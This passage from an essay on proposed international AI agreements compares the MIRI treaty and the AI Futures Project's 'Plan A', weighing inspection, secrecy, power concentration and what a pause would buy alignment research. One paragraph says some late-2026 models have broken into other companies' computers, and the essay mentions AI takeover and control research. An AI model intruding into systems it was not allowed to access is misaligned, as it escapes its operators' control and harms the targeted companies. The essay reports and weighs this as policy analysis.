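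"Plan A" is more ambitious than IFP's proposal and less restrictive than MIRI's. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project published it in July 2026. In their scenario, the United States and China agree to prevent a runaway intelligence explosion and delay superintelligence until 2040. One of them, Thomas Larsen, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that development should take "many years, maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year". Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* describes the plan as an arms control deal in which neither country has to worry that the other is cutting corners.

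The MIRI treaty tries to freeze AI near its present level. Plan A would instead make AI research transparent and let many companies and countries catch up to near the frontier, according to Buteau's *AI 2040 is a governance plan, not a forecast*. The extra competitors are meant to stop a small group from monopolising superintelligence. hardlyworking1's *Executive summary* adds that research on aligning and controlling AI would continue.

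According to Buteau, Plan A assumes that the most dangerous progress requires large data centres and scarce chips. One commenter on *AI 2040* objects that the plan does nothing to stop researchers from finding a fundamentally more efficient learning algorithm. If they found one, the plan's transparency might help it spread. MIRI's research ban addresses this directly, but it requires governments to police ideas, which is the least reliable kind of monitoring. Choosing between the plans requires judging whether a sudden breakthrough in algorithms is more likely than a research ban that works.

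### Secrecy, power and lost benefits

Companies and armies would both object to foreign inspectors. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal AI companies' secrets easily, through hacking, bribery or staff who change jobs, so inspections wouldn't give away much more. This argument is stronger for companies than for armies. Scher and colleagues would allow less intrusive methods at military sites, with fewer foreign visitors and more automatic monitoring, but they acknowledge that other members of the agreement might find this unfair. Lighter checks would also make a military site the obvious place to hide a forbidden project.

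Secrets shared during inspections could make a later race more dangerous, even if the inspectors behaved perfectly. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a narrow lead makes a race more dangerous. If inspections helped the laggard catch up and the agreement then collapsed, the two countries would start racing again from nearly the same position.

An agreement strong enough to control AI might also give too much power to whoever runs it. Governments would know where the chips were, what companies trained and which researchers had changed jobs, and under the MIRI treaty two countries could overrule everyone else. Scher and colleagues reply that the alternative is worse, because a private company that built an aligned superintelligence might leave perhaps one to ten people in control of the most powerful technology in history. This reply is strong if superintelligence is near, but if it is 50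 years away, the agreement would mean decades of surveillance to prevent something that nobody could do yet. IFP tries to reduce this problem by rejecting any new regulatory body that could easily be misused.

People would also lose any benefits that better AI could have brought, including medical treatments. How much depends on the plan. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using safe existing models and building specialised ones. Kokotajlo told Semafor that "we're not exactly de-growthers", and 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* summarises his view that the economy might double every year even during the slowdown. That is a guess about a world very different from ours, but it shows that he objects to the speed and secrecy of AI development, not to its benefits.

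MIRI's promise that people could keep existing models has become harder to honour since November 2025, when it was easy to treat those models as harmless tools. The models of late 2026 help to design their successors, and some have broken into other companies' computers. Governments would now have to decide which of them people could keep using, and for what.

### What the extra time would be worth

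Even a perfectly verified agreement would only give people more time to work out how to make AI systems safe. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If China paused too but nobody enforced the agreement elsewhere, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years. Only a worldwide agreement could last for the decades they think alignment might need.

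If one repair takes six months, as in the earlier invented example, a two-year delay allows four more repairs. But researchers can use that time only if they have relevant failures to study. Amodei opposed a pause in 2023 partly because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones, and a low cap on training could recreate that problem. Researchers could still learn from the many ways today's models misbehave, but they couldn't see which new failures appear in stronger systems.

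Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once alignment researchers had a record of solving problems over several years. They suggest that a single, internationally monitored project might then build stronger systems very carefully. Until that project began, researchers would have to earn most of their record on systems too weak to take over. Yudkowsky and Christiano disagree about whether success on those systems is good evidence of success on stronger ones, and a longer pause wouldn't settle their disagreement.
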